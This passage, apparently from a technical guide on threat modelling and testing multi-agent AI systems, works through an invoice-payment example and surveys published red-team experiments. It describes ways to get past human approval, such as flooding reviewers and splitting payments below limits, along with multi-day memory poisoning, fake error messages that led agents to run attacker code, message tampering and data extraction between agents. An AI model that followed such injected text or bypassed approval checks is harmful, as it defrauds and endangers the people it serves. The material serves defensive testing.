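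Five items score 1 in every framework. Three concern agents that plan with particular search methods, so they matter only to systems that use those methods. The fourth concerns efficiency and limited resources. The fifth is a catch-all heading, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", which can't be evidence of a gap because nobody could write specific guidance for it.

Non-determinism, which covers the ways the same input can produce different behaviour, has the lowest mean of any category, at 1.231. It is relevant to any system that reorganises itself, because it includes updates to models, tools and policies that make earlier tests out of date. But variable behaviour is often a reason tests are inconclusive, and only sometimes something an attacker does. The category accounts for 34 of the 193 items in the denominator (18%), so a list restricted to attacks would give different percentages.

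### What a year of attacks added to one list

Microsoft's revision provides another kind of evidence, because the company's AI Red Team spent twelve months attacking deployed agent systems between the two versions. For version 1.0, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (April 2025), the team had interviewed outside practitioners and consulted research, security and product teams across the company. Its members report that the attacks confirmed some predictions, contradicted others and revealed failures they had not anticipated.

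The seriousness of omitting each of the seven new categories depends on why it was missing. Three of them follow changes in technology. Supply chain compromise and MCP abuse became more important as companies connected agents to outside tools. Microsoft notes that 99 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in MCP-related software appeared in 2025. Visual attacks became more important as agents that operate a screen went into regular use. Goal hijacking is mainly a more specific kind of agent compromise, which version 1.0 already contained.

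The omission of inter-agent trust escalation, session context contamination and capability disclosure from version 1.0 is harder to attribute to new technology, because agents could already delegate tasks, accumulate information during a session and describe their own tools in April 2025. Microsoft does not state which categories its staff failed to anticipate, so this division is an interpretation. If it is right, a tester who covered every entry in version 1.0 on the day of its release would have reported 100% coverage while missing three kinds of failure that were already possible. The tester may have missed more than three, since a red team finds only the failures it happens to provoke.

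The failure that Microsoft's team exploited most consistently, bypass of human approval, was already on the list. In this failure, an agent takes an action that a person should have stopped. Microsoft reports only a "very high frequency", without counts, and the results come from its own engagements, so they don't provide a rate for other systems. They do show that a threat can still work regularly against deployed products after a year on a published list.

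The team got past human approval in several ways. It sent so many requests that people stopped reading them. It also exploited systems in which the model decides whether to ask for approval, where an attacker only has to make the model less likely to ask. In other cases, it divided a harmful action into steps that each seemed too minor to need review. In some engagements, an outside input led to data theft or access to other systems without any further human action after someone started the agent.

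In the invoice system, the company might require an employee to approve payments above €5,000. An attacker could avoid this check by sending four invoices for €4,900 each. Or the coordinator, misled by the mail reader, might tell the employee that a large payment is a routine one to a known supplier. The employee would then approve a tool call that sends the money to a new bank account. Microsoft therefore recommends writing the summary the employee sees from the tool call itself, not from the agent's description.

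Attacks can also spread over several days. For example, an email on Monday mentions that a supplier is changing banks, and the records agent saves a note in the shared memory. On Wednesday, a second email treats the change as settled, and the agent updates the note. When an invoice with the new account arrives on Friday, the coordinator finds that the account matches the company's records. Each message would seem ordinary if checked alone. Microsoft reports that detecting such attacks requires looking at behaviour across the whole session, which most of the systems it examined could not do.

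A list of separate threats is a poor guide to chains like this. Ten categories can form 90 ordered pairs and 720 sequences of three, without repeats. Nobody can test them all thoroughly, and many make no sense for a given system. Microsoft's findings suggest some priorities. Its team often combined prompt injection with memory poisoning, since one successful injection could leave an instruction in memory for later sessions. Many of its most damaging attacks began with the team learning how the system worked, often just by asking the agent.

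### Gaps that researchers predicted

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, looked for gaps by asking what is mathematically or physically possible in a system of interacting agents, instead of relying only on past incidents. They propose 17 threat classes. By their own assessment, OWASP's guide did not cover ten of these and covered the other seven only in part.

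Several of the classes need no attacker. In "goal drift", a task changes slightly each time one agent passes it to another. The company might ask the coordinator to pay undisputed invoices, the coordinator might ask the records agent for invoices without complaints, and the records agent might return every invoice with an empty complaint field, including those nobody has checked. In "hallucinated inference", one agent makes something up and the others accept it. For example, the mail reader could invent a purchase order number that the coordinator treats as real.

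Other threat classes come from attempts to make a system safer. A filter that removes suspicious text from messages can also remove information that the next agent needs. If it removes a hidden instruction from an invoice along with a sentence saying the supplier has cancelled the order, the company may pay for goods that will never arrive. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt call this context distortion. A tester who only checks whether the filter stops attacks would record a success despite the lost information.

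Whether such faults belong in a security list depends on what the list is for. A penetration tester hired to imitate an outside attacker could reasonably leave out goal drift, but a safety case for correct payments has to include it, because goal drift can send money to the wrong place even if nobody intended it.

The 17 classes overlap, so they should not simply be added to the denominator when calculating coverage. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt point out that hallucinated inference can lead to goal drift and to "reasoning collapse", a breakdown in the logic of a plan. Their assessment dates from August 2025, four months before the OWASP Top 10 appeared. That list has entries for insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents, which address part of what they found missing. A tester should therefore compare each proposed class with the edition in use instead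 of repeating the verdict "not covered".

Some of Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's predictions have held up fairly well. They described agents that gain more authority through delegation than anyone intended, and Microsoft's later list includes a closely related threat, inter-agent trust escalation. In their version an agent inherits permissions by mistake, while in Microsoft's category the agent falsely claims them. Either way, an agent can get access to a payment tool that it should not be able to use.

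### Lists as prompts for thought

People who maintain threat lists can reply that critics misunderstand what the lists are for. Microsoft calls its taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". It advises readers to ask of each category whether the failure can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether anything would detect or prevent it. An incomplete list can still be valuable when used this way, because asking about one threat often leads an analyst to another that isn't listed.

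This is a good defence of the lists, but not of percentages calculated from them. Microsoft also does more than offer the seven categories as prompts for thought. On the same page, it tells red teams to add them to their coverage matrix and treat them as mandatory. Someone will then want to tick each category off, and the earlier study of detection products shows why that is a problem. In that study, a technique with a single rule added as much to the score as one with many.

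Testers can keep some of the benefit of both uses by writing down their answers to Microsoft's questions. They record the conditions for each threat that seems possible and then test it, and they record the mechanism that rules out any threat that seems impossible. For example, they can skip attacks through a graphical interface if the agents do not operate a screen and nothing can give them one later. A threat should stay in the coverage denominator if the only reason to exclude it is that nobody has seen the attack happen.

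### Lists for the invoice system

The OWASP Top 10 is a sensible base for the invoice company because it is short, deals specifically with agents, and is easy for managers to understand. Two of Microsoft's seven categories, visual attacks and capability disclosure, add new entries to the list. The other five are equivalent to existing entries or fit under them. Visual attacks belong on the list even though the agents do not operate a screen, because suppliers send scanned invoices and the mail reader has to interpret the images.

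Four classes from Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt are also worth adding as separate entries, since the company wants correct payments as well as protection from thieves: goal drift, hallucinated inference, context distortion and confusion between contexts. In the last of these, an agent mixes up material from other agents with different roles. The coordinator might mistake a supplier's sentence quoted by the mail reader for a finding by the records agent. Goal drift and hallucinated inference overlap with OWASP's entries on cascading failures and tool misuse, but tests for those entries usually start with an attacker, and these faults can start without one.

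None of these lists was written for this company's permitted configurations, so the tester has to derive some entries from the inventory. Microsoft names agents that start other agents as a capability that will produce further failure modes, which means that even its current list may be thin on this subject. Three entries suit the example:

- an agent keeps confidential data in its history after giving up the tool that supplied it
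- an agent that has already read a hostile invoice receives another tool
- a second mail reader starts with instructions or trust that it should not have

| Origin of the entry | Entries added to the total |
|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | 10 |
| Microsoft's new categories | 2 |
| Classes proposed for the OWASP guide | 4 |
| The company's own inventory | 3 |
| Total | 19 |

ATLAS supplies specific techniques for testing these entries, and the tester records which version was used. Techniques with evidence from outside the laboratory are a reasonable place to start, though attackers can also learn the others from research papers. The MAESTRO layers are a final check that the entries cover more than the language model, including parts such as the message service. Neither list changes the total of 19.

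The 193 items from Nguyen and colleagues are more useful here as a source of ideas than as the total for measuring coverage. For example, their items on approval include requests that are approved automatically when nobody answers in time. An attacker could exploit this by submitting a request on a Friday evening. If the company's approval screen has such a default, the tester can add it under OWASP's entry on people who trust agents too much. The tester can leave out the items on graphics processors because the company has none.

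## Building the coverage table

The invoice system's list of 19 entries includes threats such as goal hijacking and memory poisoning. A name like "goal hijacking" is too general to test because it doesn't specify where the attack starts, which agents it passes through or what harm it does. A coverage table adds those details. Each row describes one path from an attacker to a harm in a stated class of configurations, and the last cell records how thoroughly anyone has examined that path.

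### From threats to paths

Checking a system part by part can miss attacks like the one on the invoice system, in which every part works as designed. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, illustrates this with STRIDE, an older method for checking each component for six kinds of threat. In his example, a company assistant has a mailbox that requires a login, a retrieval step that filters its input, restricted access to the model's instructions, and tools that check permissions. Every component passes, but an attack like EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot that required no click from the user, would still succeed because each step uses a component as its designers intended. Schneider draws on his own security reviews and doesn't count how often this happens.

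He recommends starting from each entry point, writing a concrete scenario, and asking at every step what could go wrong and which control would stop it. To keep the scenario specific, the analyst writes one sentence with an attacker, a goal and an impact. For the invoice system, the sentence could be "As a fraudster posing as a supplier, I want the mail reader to report my invoice as approved, so that the company pays me." This format doesn't suit accidental faults such as goal drift, so for those the analyst has to describe the starting error instead.

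Yang and colleagues describe an attack more formally, by the adversary's position, the interfaces the attack crosses and the resulting risk. The adversary can be an outsider, an authorised user, someone who controls one of the agents, or someone who controls shared infrastructure such as the message service. The six interfaces are admission to the system, message transfer, stored state, the use of authority, group decisions, and detection and intervention. In the invoice attack, an outsider's text enters through admission, travels in two messages and reaches the payments agent's authority to pay. The resulting risk is that an agent uses its authority outside the purpose for which the company granted it.

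Across the research they reviewed, Yang and colleagues found eight recurring paths:

| Path | Usual starting position | Example in the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Admission and composition: inputs that seem harmless separately do harm together | outsider or user | one email supplies a bank account and another calls it approved |
| Propagation and persistence: a local compromise spreads or outlives its source | outsider or controlled agent | a false account enters the shared memory, where every agent can read it |
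| Routing and role manipulation: the attacker changes who receives what, or who does what | controlled agent or infrastructure | the message service sends payment requests around the coordinator |
| Coordination and collective manipulation: supposedly independent judgements are not independent | controlled agent | none at present, because the coordinator decides alone; if two agents had to approve large payments, one could talk the other into agreeing |
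| Steering by peers or stored state: other agents gradually shift a protected goal | controlled agent | the coordinator moves from paying correct invoices to paying quickly |
| Leakage between agents: protected information reaches an agent or person who should not have it | user, controlled agent or infrastructure | the records agent passes bank details to an agent that does not need them |
| Delegation and authority escalation: a request gains authority as agents pass it on | outsider or controlled agent | the coordinator turns the mail reader's false summary into a payment request |
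| Interference with shared resources or controls: one participant blocks the others | controlled agent or infrastructure | the mail reader floods the coordinator and nobody pays the bills |

One attack can combine several paths, as the invoice attack does with admission and delegation. The eight paths are therefore better used to check for missing rows than as the denominator of a coverage score. Yang and colleagues found little direct evidence on steering and resource interference, but a lack of experiments doesn't justify omitting those rows.

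### The columns

Most of the columns come from the four-part mapping proposed by Baek and colleagues, who write a threat as

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

S is the surface the threat affects, such as an agent's reasoning, memory or tools. B is the boundary through which hostile information or authority enters or spreads, such as the one between an agent and a tool. P is the security property the threat violates, such as confidentiality or the integrity of actions (agents act only within their authority). A is the set of architectures in which researchers have tested the threat. Each part can have several labels.

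Labeling the boundary an attack crosses separately from the property it violates distinguishes attacks that would otherwise look alike. Baek and colleagues compare AiTM, in which an attacker changes messages between agents to alter their answers, with MAMA, in which one agent extracts personal data held by another. Both attacks cross the boundary between agents, but AiTM violates the integrity of the agents' goals, while MAMA violates confidentiality. A test that checks only for changed answers would miss the data leak in MAMA.

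The mapping needs two changes before it can serve as a coverage table. Its labels have no order, and labels in the same row need not have occurred together in any experiment, so the table also needs the path written out step by step. The architecture label also describes past research and not the system under test. The invoice table replaces it with a configuration class, a group of configurations that the tester has a reason to examine together. It uses three:

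- the starting configuration
- configurations that a permitted change can produce
- configurations that only a forbidden change can produce, which the system can enter if enforcement fails

### Evidence statuses

The last column needs more than a tick. Six statuses are enough to separate the common cases:

| Status | Meaning | What the cell must record |
|---|---|---|
| Not considered | nobody has examined this path in this configuration class | nothing yet |
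| Possible, untested | someone traced the path and found nothing that rules it out | the trace and its date |
| Ruled out with a reason | a fact about the system makes a step impossible | the fact, and what keeps it true |
| Tested with fixed attacks | testers ran prepared attacks without adjusting them | the attacks, the number of runs and the results |
| Tested by an adaptive attacker | the attacker changed the attack after seeing how the system responded | the attacker's knowledge, access and budget, and the results |
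| Prevented by a mechanism | a control outside the model blocks a step, and testers have made it refuse | the control, its limits and the recorded refusal |

A status describes how someone examined the path, so the table has to show the result beside it. For example, an adaptive attacker may examine a path well and steal money through it, which shows that the system is unsafe.

"Prevented by a mechanism" is the strongest claim in the table and the easiest to overstate. Yang and colleagues ask five questions of any defence: which path it targets, what it can observe, where it can intervene, what it has to trust, and what recovery is possible if it fails. For example, the gate that compares the bank account in a payment request with the supplier records targets payments to unknown accounts. It observes only the request and intervenes before the money leaves. It has to trust the supplier records,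 and it works only if every payment tool is behind it. If it fails, the company can only ask the bank to return the money. In the example, an outside vendor runs the records server, so the gate does not prevent an attack by someone who has taken over that server and can also change the records.

### The trouble with "not applicable"

None of the invoice agents can run code at the time of the test, so a tester might write "not applicable" beside OWASP's entry on unexpected code execution. If the records server later offers a tool that adds up invoices by running a short script, an agent will be able to run code once the client reloads its list of tools.

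"Not applicable" is the riskiest entry because it removes a row from both the test plan and the total used to calculate coverage. If eight of ten rows are tested and the other two are marked "not applicable", the tester can report 100% coverage. An untested row remains visible as a gap, so someone may eventually test it, but the table includes no reminder to recheck "not applicable" rows when the tools change.

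The safer entry is "ruled out with a reason", together with the event that would make that reason invalid. For code execution, the cell could read "the gateway passes calls only to the six listed tools; reopen if anyone edits that list". If the tester can't name something outside the model that blocks access to the tool, the status should be "possible, untested".

Readers can also make this mistake with a published table. In Baek and colleagues' taxonomy, the row on poisoned tools lists only the single-agent architecture, because the studies they reviewed had tested the threat only there. They state that a threat may still apply to architectures its row omits, so a company with four agents still has to consider poisoned tools.

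### Eight rows for the invoice system

Testers can generate rows by taking a path in the starting configuration and asking what each permitted change would do to it. The statuses below are illustrative. One path begins with a tool description, and the rest begin with hostile text in an email.

| Path | Entry boundary | Affected component | Violated property | Configuration class | Evidence status |
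|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mail reader → coordinator → payments agent pays | agent–tool (read mail) | mail reader's reasoning | integrity of actions | starting | tested by an adaptive attacker; attack succeeded |
| 2. Mail reader → payments agent pays, by a direct route | agent–tool (read mail) | mail reader's reasoning | integrity of actions | forbidden change | prevented: the message service refused the route |
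| 3. Payments agent borrows the mail tool, reads the invoice and pays | agent–tool (read mail) | payments agent's reasoning | integrity of actions | permitted change | possible, untested |
| 4. Mail reader → coordinator → records agent saves a false account → later payment | agent–tool (read mail) | shared memory | integrity of stored knowledge | starting | tested with fixed attacks; attacks failed |
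| 5. Records agent borrows the mail tool and saves a false account → later payment | agent–tool (read mail) | shared memory | integrity of stored knowledge | permitted change | not considered |
| 6. Mail reader still has bank details from an earlier record query → coordinator emails them out | agent–tool (read mail) | mail reader's history | confidentiality | permitted change | possible, untested |
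| 7. Rewritten tool description → records agent → coordinator → payments agent pays | agent–tool (query records) | records agent's reasoning | integrity of actions | starting | tested with fixed attacks; attacks failed |
| 8. Mail reader → coordinator uses a new tool that runs code | agent–tool (read mail) | company's computers | integrity of actions | forbidden change | ruled out: the gateway passes only the six listed tools |

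The entry boundary includes the tool's name because "agent–tool" alone would be the same in every row. Baek and colleagues use that label for any content a tool returns, whatever document or service it comes from.

The third row shows a mistake in the company's rules, which let any agent hold the tool for reading mail. With that tool, the payments agent can read a hostile invoice and pay it without going through the mail reader or the coordinator. The rule seemed safe because reading mail does no damage. The company can forbid any agent from holding both tools, or it can put a gate on the payment tool. The row should stay open until it does one of these.

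The table also has no row for interference with shared resources, one of the eight recurring paths, although a flood of invoices could stop the company from paying its bills. Collective manipulation, another of the eight, is missing too, but that omission is easier to justify because the coordinator decides alone and no permitted change alters that.

### What counting categories hides

The eight rows fall under four OWASP categories: goal hijacking, memory poisoning, supply-chain vulnerabilities and unexpected code execution. If the tester reports the ruled-out code execution row separately, seven rows in three categories remain.

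| What the tester counts | Examined | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Categories with at least one tested or prevented path | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Paths | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| Paths that need a permitted change | 0 of 3 | 0% |

All three unexamined paths appear only after the system reorganises itself. The category figure hides them because each belongs to a category the tester had already examined through another path.

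Published safety tests for agents have a related gap. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a language model list workable sequences of tool calls and then write user requests that would lead an agent through them. This produced 500 tests, 20 for each of 25 patterns. To find out what an existing benchmark already covered, they turned its cases into short safety rules and added the rules one by one to the agent's instructions. Across three benchmarks and 12 environments, more than 20% of the new cases remained unsafe.

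That figure is only a rough measure of missing tests. A case can remain unsafe because no rule applies to it, or because the model does not follow a rule that does. The main experiments used small, inexpensive models from 2024, which may follow rules less reliably than current ones. Another language model judged what was unsafe. The requests came from ordinary or careless users, so the study did not measure resistance to attackers.

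Chen and colleagues treat an unsafe pattern as new only if stopping it requires a protection that the existing rules lack. This criterion is useful for deciding which attacks need separate rows in the table. A check at the coordinator could stop the original invoice attack but not the one in which the payments agent reads its own mail, so the two should have separate rows even though both use a hidden instruction.

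### Covering combinations of switches

The tester still has to choose which configurations to run the attacks in. The 12 possible links and 24 possible pairings of agent and tool make 36 on/off switches, which have far too many combinations to try. Combinatorial testing uses a small set of configurations that together include every combination of settings for any small group of switches. Software testers often use groups of two.

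Thirty-six switches form 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs. Each pair has four settings (both on, both off, or either one on alone), which makes 2,520 settings to cover. One configuration sets every switch, so it covers 630 of them.

The smallest set that covers all pairs has nine configurations. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give the exact rule: for k switches, the minimum is the smallest n for which

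C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) ≥ k

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. Eight configurations can handle C(7, 4) = 35 switches, which is one too few, while nine can handle C(8, 5) = 56.

A tester can check the construction by hand. The table has one configuration in which every switch is off, plus eight more. Each switch is on in a different group of five of those eight. Any two groups of five out of eight overlap, so any two switches are both on in at least one configuration. The groups differ, so each switch is also on somewhere without the other, and both are off in the first configuration. Reversing on and off for any switch in all nine configurations keeps all pairs covered, so the tester can make the first configuration match the system's real starting configuration. SageMath's *Covering arrays* documents a function that builds such arrays.

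Covering every pair of switches does not guarantee that any configuration contains a particular attack path. The invoice attack needs four switches on: the mail reader holds the mail tool, the mail reader can message the coordinator, the coordinator can message the payments agent, and the payments agent holds the payment tool. The following five configurations cover every pair among those four switches.

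| Configuration | Mail tool | Reader to coordinator | Coordinator to payments | Payment tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on | on |
| 4 | on | on | off | on |
| 5 | on | on | on | off |

Every row has at least one switch off that the attack needs, so the tester could report 100% pair coverage without ever running a test in which the attack could work.

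With 36 switches, there are 58,905 groups of four. Each group has 16 possible on/off settings, which makes 942,480 in total. Nine configurations can cover at most nine of the 16 settings for any group, or 56%. If the tester instead draws nine configurations at random, with each switch equally likely to be on or off, the chance that at least one has all four needed switches on is 1 − (15/16)⁹, or about 44%.

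The starting configuration already has those four switches on, so any test plan that includes it can expose the original attack. The plan can still miss equally long paths that appear only after a change. Random configurations are even less likely to cover longer paths. The attack that saves a false account for a later payment needs six switches on, and the chance that at least one of nine random configurations has all six on is only 13%.

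Turning on all 36 switches would make all these paths available, but it would also give the agents many other tools and routes to choose from, so an attack might fail without using the path in question. Some attacks also require a switch to be off, for example when a missing route prevents an agent from checking a claim.

Enforced rules make thorough combinations much cheaper. The company's rules leave 12 switches free, and Lawrence and colleagues' results give these minimums:

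| Combinations of free switches | Settings | Fewest configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 264 | 7 |
| Groups of three | 1,760 | 15 |
| Groups of four | 7,920 | 24 |
| Groups of six | 59,136 | between 96 and 128 |

The fixed switches have the same settings in every permitted configuration, so 24 configurations include every path that needs up to four free switches, however many fixed ones it also uses. Running each of the 19 list entries once in each configuration would take 456 runs. Without the rules, the number of tests needed is closer to that in an example described by AFCEA, a defence communications and electronics association. For 34 on/off switches, a NIST tool covered all groups of three in 33 tests and all groups of six in 522.

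None of these sets covers the order of changes. To test for bank details that stay in the mail reader's history, the tester has to lend the agent the record query tool, let the agent use it, take it back, and only then send the hostile invoice.

### Ordinary faults and chosen attacks

The case for testing small combinations of factors comes from research on ordinary software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most of the failures it studied, and that progressively fewer involved three or more. NIST's FAQ adds that it has not seen a failure involving more than six. In several studies, tests covering all groups of four to six factors detected every fault that exhaustive testing had found. NIST still says there is no guarantee of finding all defects.

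This is good evidence about accidental faults, which is why testers adopted the method. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because an attacker can look for the exceptions. If testing pairs revealed 95% of the dangerous combinations, the remaining 5% would be a small concern for most software, but an attacker needs only one of them. Longer attack paths through several agents also tend to need more switches, since every hand-over requires a link and the harmful step requires a tool.

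Conventional software usually fails again when a tester repeats the same inputs, but a language model may ignore a hidden instruction on one run and follow it on the next. Testing a configuration once may therefore miss a dangerous path. For the invoice system, covering groups of four free switches is a reasonable minimum, with additional configurations for any longer path in the coverage table.

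### Reviewing a coverage table

A reviewer can find many faults by sorting the table. Sorting by configuration class shows whether all the tested rows belong to the starting configuration. Sorting by test number shows whether one test is used as evidence for many rows. One test can support many rows only if its log shows that the attack reached the step that distinguishes each path from the others. For example, if the mail reader ignored an injection, the test provides no evidence about what the records agent would have saved to memory.

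Sorting the rows by harm shows which defences block only one route. Six of the eight rows above end in a wrong payment, but blocking the direct route from the mail reader to the payments agent affects only one of them. Yang and colleagues warn that protecting one step is not enough if another route leads to the same result. The reviewer should therefore look for a control that all the routes must pass through, then check whether its assumptions fail in particular rows. The gate, for example, relies on the supplier records, which can't be trusted when an attacker controls the records server.

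Some cells name a control without showing that it works. OWASP publishes a crosswalk that links its ten risks to the requirements of AIUC-1, an audited standard for AI agents. Schneider quotes the crosswalk's warning that a link "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". A requirement number in the status column is therefore a claim that still needs evidence. If the status is "prevented by a mechanism", the reviewer can ask for a log entry in which the control refused a call. That status is wrong if the only control is a sentence in the agent's instructions.

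Rows can also disappear from the count when someone merges a failed path with a successful one or changes a gap to "not applicable". Comparing the current table with an earlier version shows these changes. The reviewer should recalculate the percentage with every excluded row restored and read the reason for each exclusion.

A missing row is the hardest fault to see in a coverage table. MAESTRO's *Threat Identification Checklists* partly address this by adding a cross-layer list and a blind-spot list to the lists for each layer of the technology. A reviewer can also choose a few permitted configurations at random, pick a harm in each and work backwards to every place where an outsider's text can enter. In a configuration where the payments agent holds the mail tool, it takes the reviewer about a minute to find the path that the company's own rules left open.

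## What published attack experiments have and have not covered

Nobody has tested three of the eight paths in the invoice system's coverage table. Published experiments can suggest attacks to try on those paths, and can show that a step that looked far-fetched has worked somewhere. They can't change a path's status to "tested", because the status describes only this company's system. Two reviews from 2026 counted what researchers had tried.

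### What two audits counted

Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of threats to agents and selected 22 experiments to examine closely. Each had to carry out an attack on an agent or multi-agent system, describe the target and outcome in enough detail, and release material others could inspect, such as code or attack texts. Sixteen of the 22 tested single agents and six tested multi-agent systems. Of the 11 security benchmarks (reusable sets of test tasks) in the review, ten were for single agents. Seven of the 22 experiments tested a defence, and only two of those involved several agents.

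Yang and colleagues selected the 44 of their 197 works whose main contribution is a security evaluation of multi-agent systems, including some without public code or data. In 42 of these, the same agents took part throughout. In the other two, agents could start new ones, within limits and under a single administrator.

Each audit describes only the works it selected. The first excludes every experiment with no public release. The second leaves out AiTM, the attack on messages between agents, presumably because that paper's main contribution is a new attack. Only the TAMAS benchmark and the MAMA study of leaks appear in both. So "16 of 22" is not the single-agent share of all research on agent security, and a path that neither audit lists may still have been tried.

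Four multi-agent experiments from 2025 resemble the invoice system closely enough to be useful. Newer models have since replaced the ones they used, so the percentages from those experiments don't predict how a system built today would behave.

### Hostile text relayed by honest agents

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, studied an attack they call control-flow hijacking, which is much like the one on the invoice system. A coordinator receives content from other agents, such as the text of a file, and status information, such as error messages. It uses the status information to decide which agent to call next. The attacker controls a file or web page and makes its text look like an error message. In the simplest case, the file-reading agent reports that viewing the file requires running it first. The coordinator treats this as an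 ordinary obstacle and asks a code-running agent to run the file, which starts the attacker's program on the user's computer.

One study tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, mostly with default settings. A malicious web page got the systems to run the attacker's code 45–64% of the time, averaged across models, and every time for some combinations of model and coordinator. Previously known injection attacks almost never succeeded on the same task. A tester who tried only those would have recorded "tested with fixed attacks; attacks failed", even though a different kind of malicious text worked about half the time.

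An individual agent's refusal did not always stop an attack. In one AutoGen run, the agent that writes code refused to produce anything malicious. The file agent then wrote a dangerous program as an example and added a comment warning against executing it, but the agent that runs code executed it.

An attacker could use the same trick in a supplier's email without asking anyone to pay. The email might say that the invoice can't be displayed until someone updates the supplier's bank details. The mail reader would report the problem accurately, and the coordinator might try to solve it by asking the records agent to save the new account in shared memory.

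Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, tested a wider range of attacks. They set up five teams of four agents, one each for news, education, finance, healthcare and law, and wrote ten cases per team for each of six attacks, 300 in all. They added 100 harmless tasks to check whether the systems still did their jobs. They tested ten models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. To decide whether an attack had succeeded, they combined a language model's judgement with a check of which tools the agents had called.

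Hidden instructions in retrieved material succeeded in 27.4% of cases on average under Magentic-One, an AutoGen arrangement with a central coordinator, and in 56.4% when the agents took turns in a fixed order. Under Swarm, where each agent picks the next one, the average over the ten models works out to 51.8%. The benchmark gives the agents an attack tool alongside their normal ones, so these figures measure how often text can get an agent to use a harmful tool it already has. The payments agent has such a tool from the start.

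The scoring rule made one attack look weaker than it was. Agents instructed to collude succeeded in about 4% of cases under Magentic-One, but a case counted as a success only if both agents completed their malicious tasks. A company that lost money to one agent would probably consider the attack successful even if the other agent failed.

### Why chains do badly in one experiment and well in another

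Two of the experiments compare network shapes, such as a chain, where each agent talks only to its neighbours in a line, and a complete network, where every agent talks to every other. Their results on which shape is safest seem to be opposite.

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces AiTM, an attack limited to reading and altering the messages sent to one victim agent. A separate language model reads each intercepted message, evaluates how well its previous instruction worked and writes a better one. The goal was either a refusal to do the task or a particular wrong output, such as an answer letter moved four places along the alphabet or an extra function in a program. The agents used GPT-4o and ran in the AutoGen and Camel frameworks.

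Attack success rates ranged from 40.7% to 99.3%. The chain was the most vulnerable network shape in 12 of the 16 combinations of framework, dataset and goal, and the complete network was the most vulnerable in the other four. For biology questions in AutoGen, the attacker got the prescribed wrong answer 93.1% of the time in the chain, compared with 43.9% in the complete network.

*Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measured leaks of private information in its MAMA experiments. One agent in a group of four to six receives a document with invented personal data. Another agent, the attacker, asks for information as though the shared task required it. Liu and colleagues chose this approach because an attacker openly told to steal data often refused. For up to ten rounds, each agent sees its neighbours' answers. The score is the share of the personal details that the attacker's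 final answer reveals.

In these tests, chains and trees leaked least, while complete networks were among those that leaked most. The choice of model changed how much leaked but not this broad pattern. More leaked when the attacker was closer to the agent holding the document, or when that agent was more central in the network. Most leaks happened in the early rounds. Details such as places leaked more readily than identity numbers, so an average over all details may understate the risk for some and overstate it for others.

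Both results make sense because messages in a chain can take only one route. An attacker who alters the messages to the middle agent can influence everything later agents learn, and those agents have no second source to compare it with. But an attacker at one end who wants a secret from the other needs every agent in between to pass it on, and any of them may leave it out. In a complete network, an honest agent can contradict a false message, but the agent with the secret can also send it directly to the attacker.

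Neither experiment supports a general ranking of network shapes. In the AiTM results, the order changed depending on which agent was attacked. In the default tests, the attacker altered messages to the second of three agents. Moving the attack to the third agent in the complete network raised success on the biology questions from 43.9% to 95.3%, slightly above the chain's 93.1%. The networks also differed in more than shape. The chain had three agents and the tree had six. The chain's last agent gave the answer, while in the complete network a separate model read the whole discussion and decided.

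The attack's wording also affected how often it succeeded. In the AutoGen complete network, the least persuasive version of the attacker succeeded on 13.6% of the biology questions, compared with 43.9% for the most persuasive version.

He et al. also attacked two existing multi-agent programs that write software. Against MetaGPT, which works as a chain, the attack succeeded in at least 75% of cases whichever agent they chose. Against ChatDev, it succeeded in 45–69% of cases through the chief technology officer and programmer agents, which take part in writing the code, but never through the chief executive and chief product officer agents. Recording the attacker's position and the property at risk in a coverage table is therefore more useful than recording that the system is a chain.

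AiTM requires an attacker who can alter messages, such as someone who controls the message service. The outsider who mails invoices can't do this. *MIRROR* (2026) describes the communication between agents as still largely unprotected, though this claim also helps justify the defence it proposes. That defence depends on a message having several independent routes, but the invoice system has only one message service, so its routes could all fail together. The defence also doesn't protect against a compromised agent.

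### Whether interaction caused the failure

An attack that works on four agents might have worked just as often on a single agent with the same tools. If so, checks between agents won't help much. Yang and colleagues call a failure "inherited" if it remains largely unchanged without the interaction, "amplified" if interaction makes it more likely or more harmful, and "composition-induced" if it appears only when agents or steps are combined.

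To tell these apart, a tester can run a matched single-agent comparison. In the invoice system, one agent would get all six tools and the whole job, using the same model as the four agents. The tester would send the same 100 hostile invoices to both versions and count the payments to the attacker. These results are invented:

| One agent | Four agents | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 payments | 31 payments | inherited |
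| 10 payments | 40 payments | amplified |
| 0 payments | 40 payments | composition-induced |
| 40 payments | 10 payments | the division of work helped |

The comparison is fair only if the model, tools, invoices and number of attempts are the same. It also needs to include legitimate invoices, because otherwise an agent that refuses every payment would appear secure.

Some failures, such as collusion, can't happen with a single agent. To test for these, the tester keeps all the agents and changes one relation between them. Suppose an email leads the records agent to save a false account in the shared memory, and a wrong payment follows two days later. The tester can repeat the run but block the coordinator from reading the memory. If the wrong payment stops while honest payments continue, the attack depended on the memory. Cutting the link from the coordinator to the payments agent would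 be a poor test because it would stop every payment.

A similar method works for inputs that do harm only in combination. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment that tested each fragment of a split instruction alone and then combined them. The invoice tester could send an email that supplies a bank account and one that describes the account as approved, first separately and then together.

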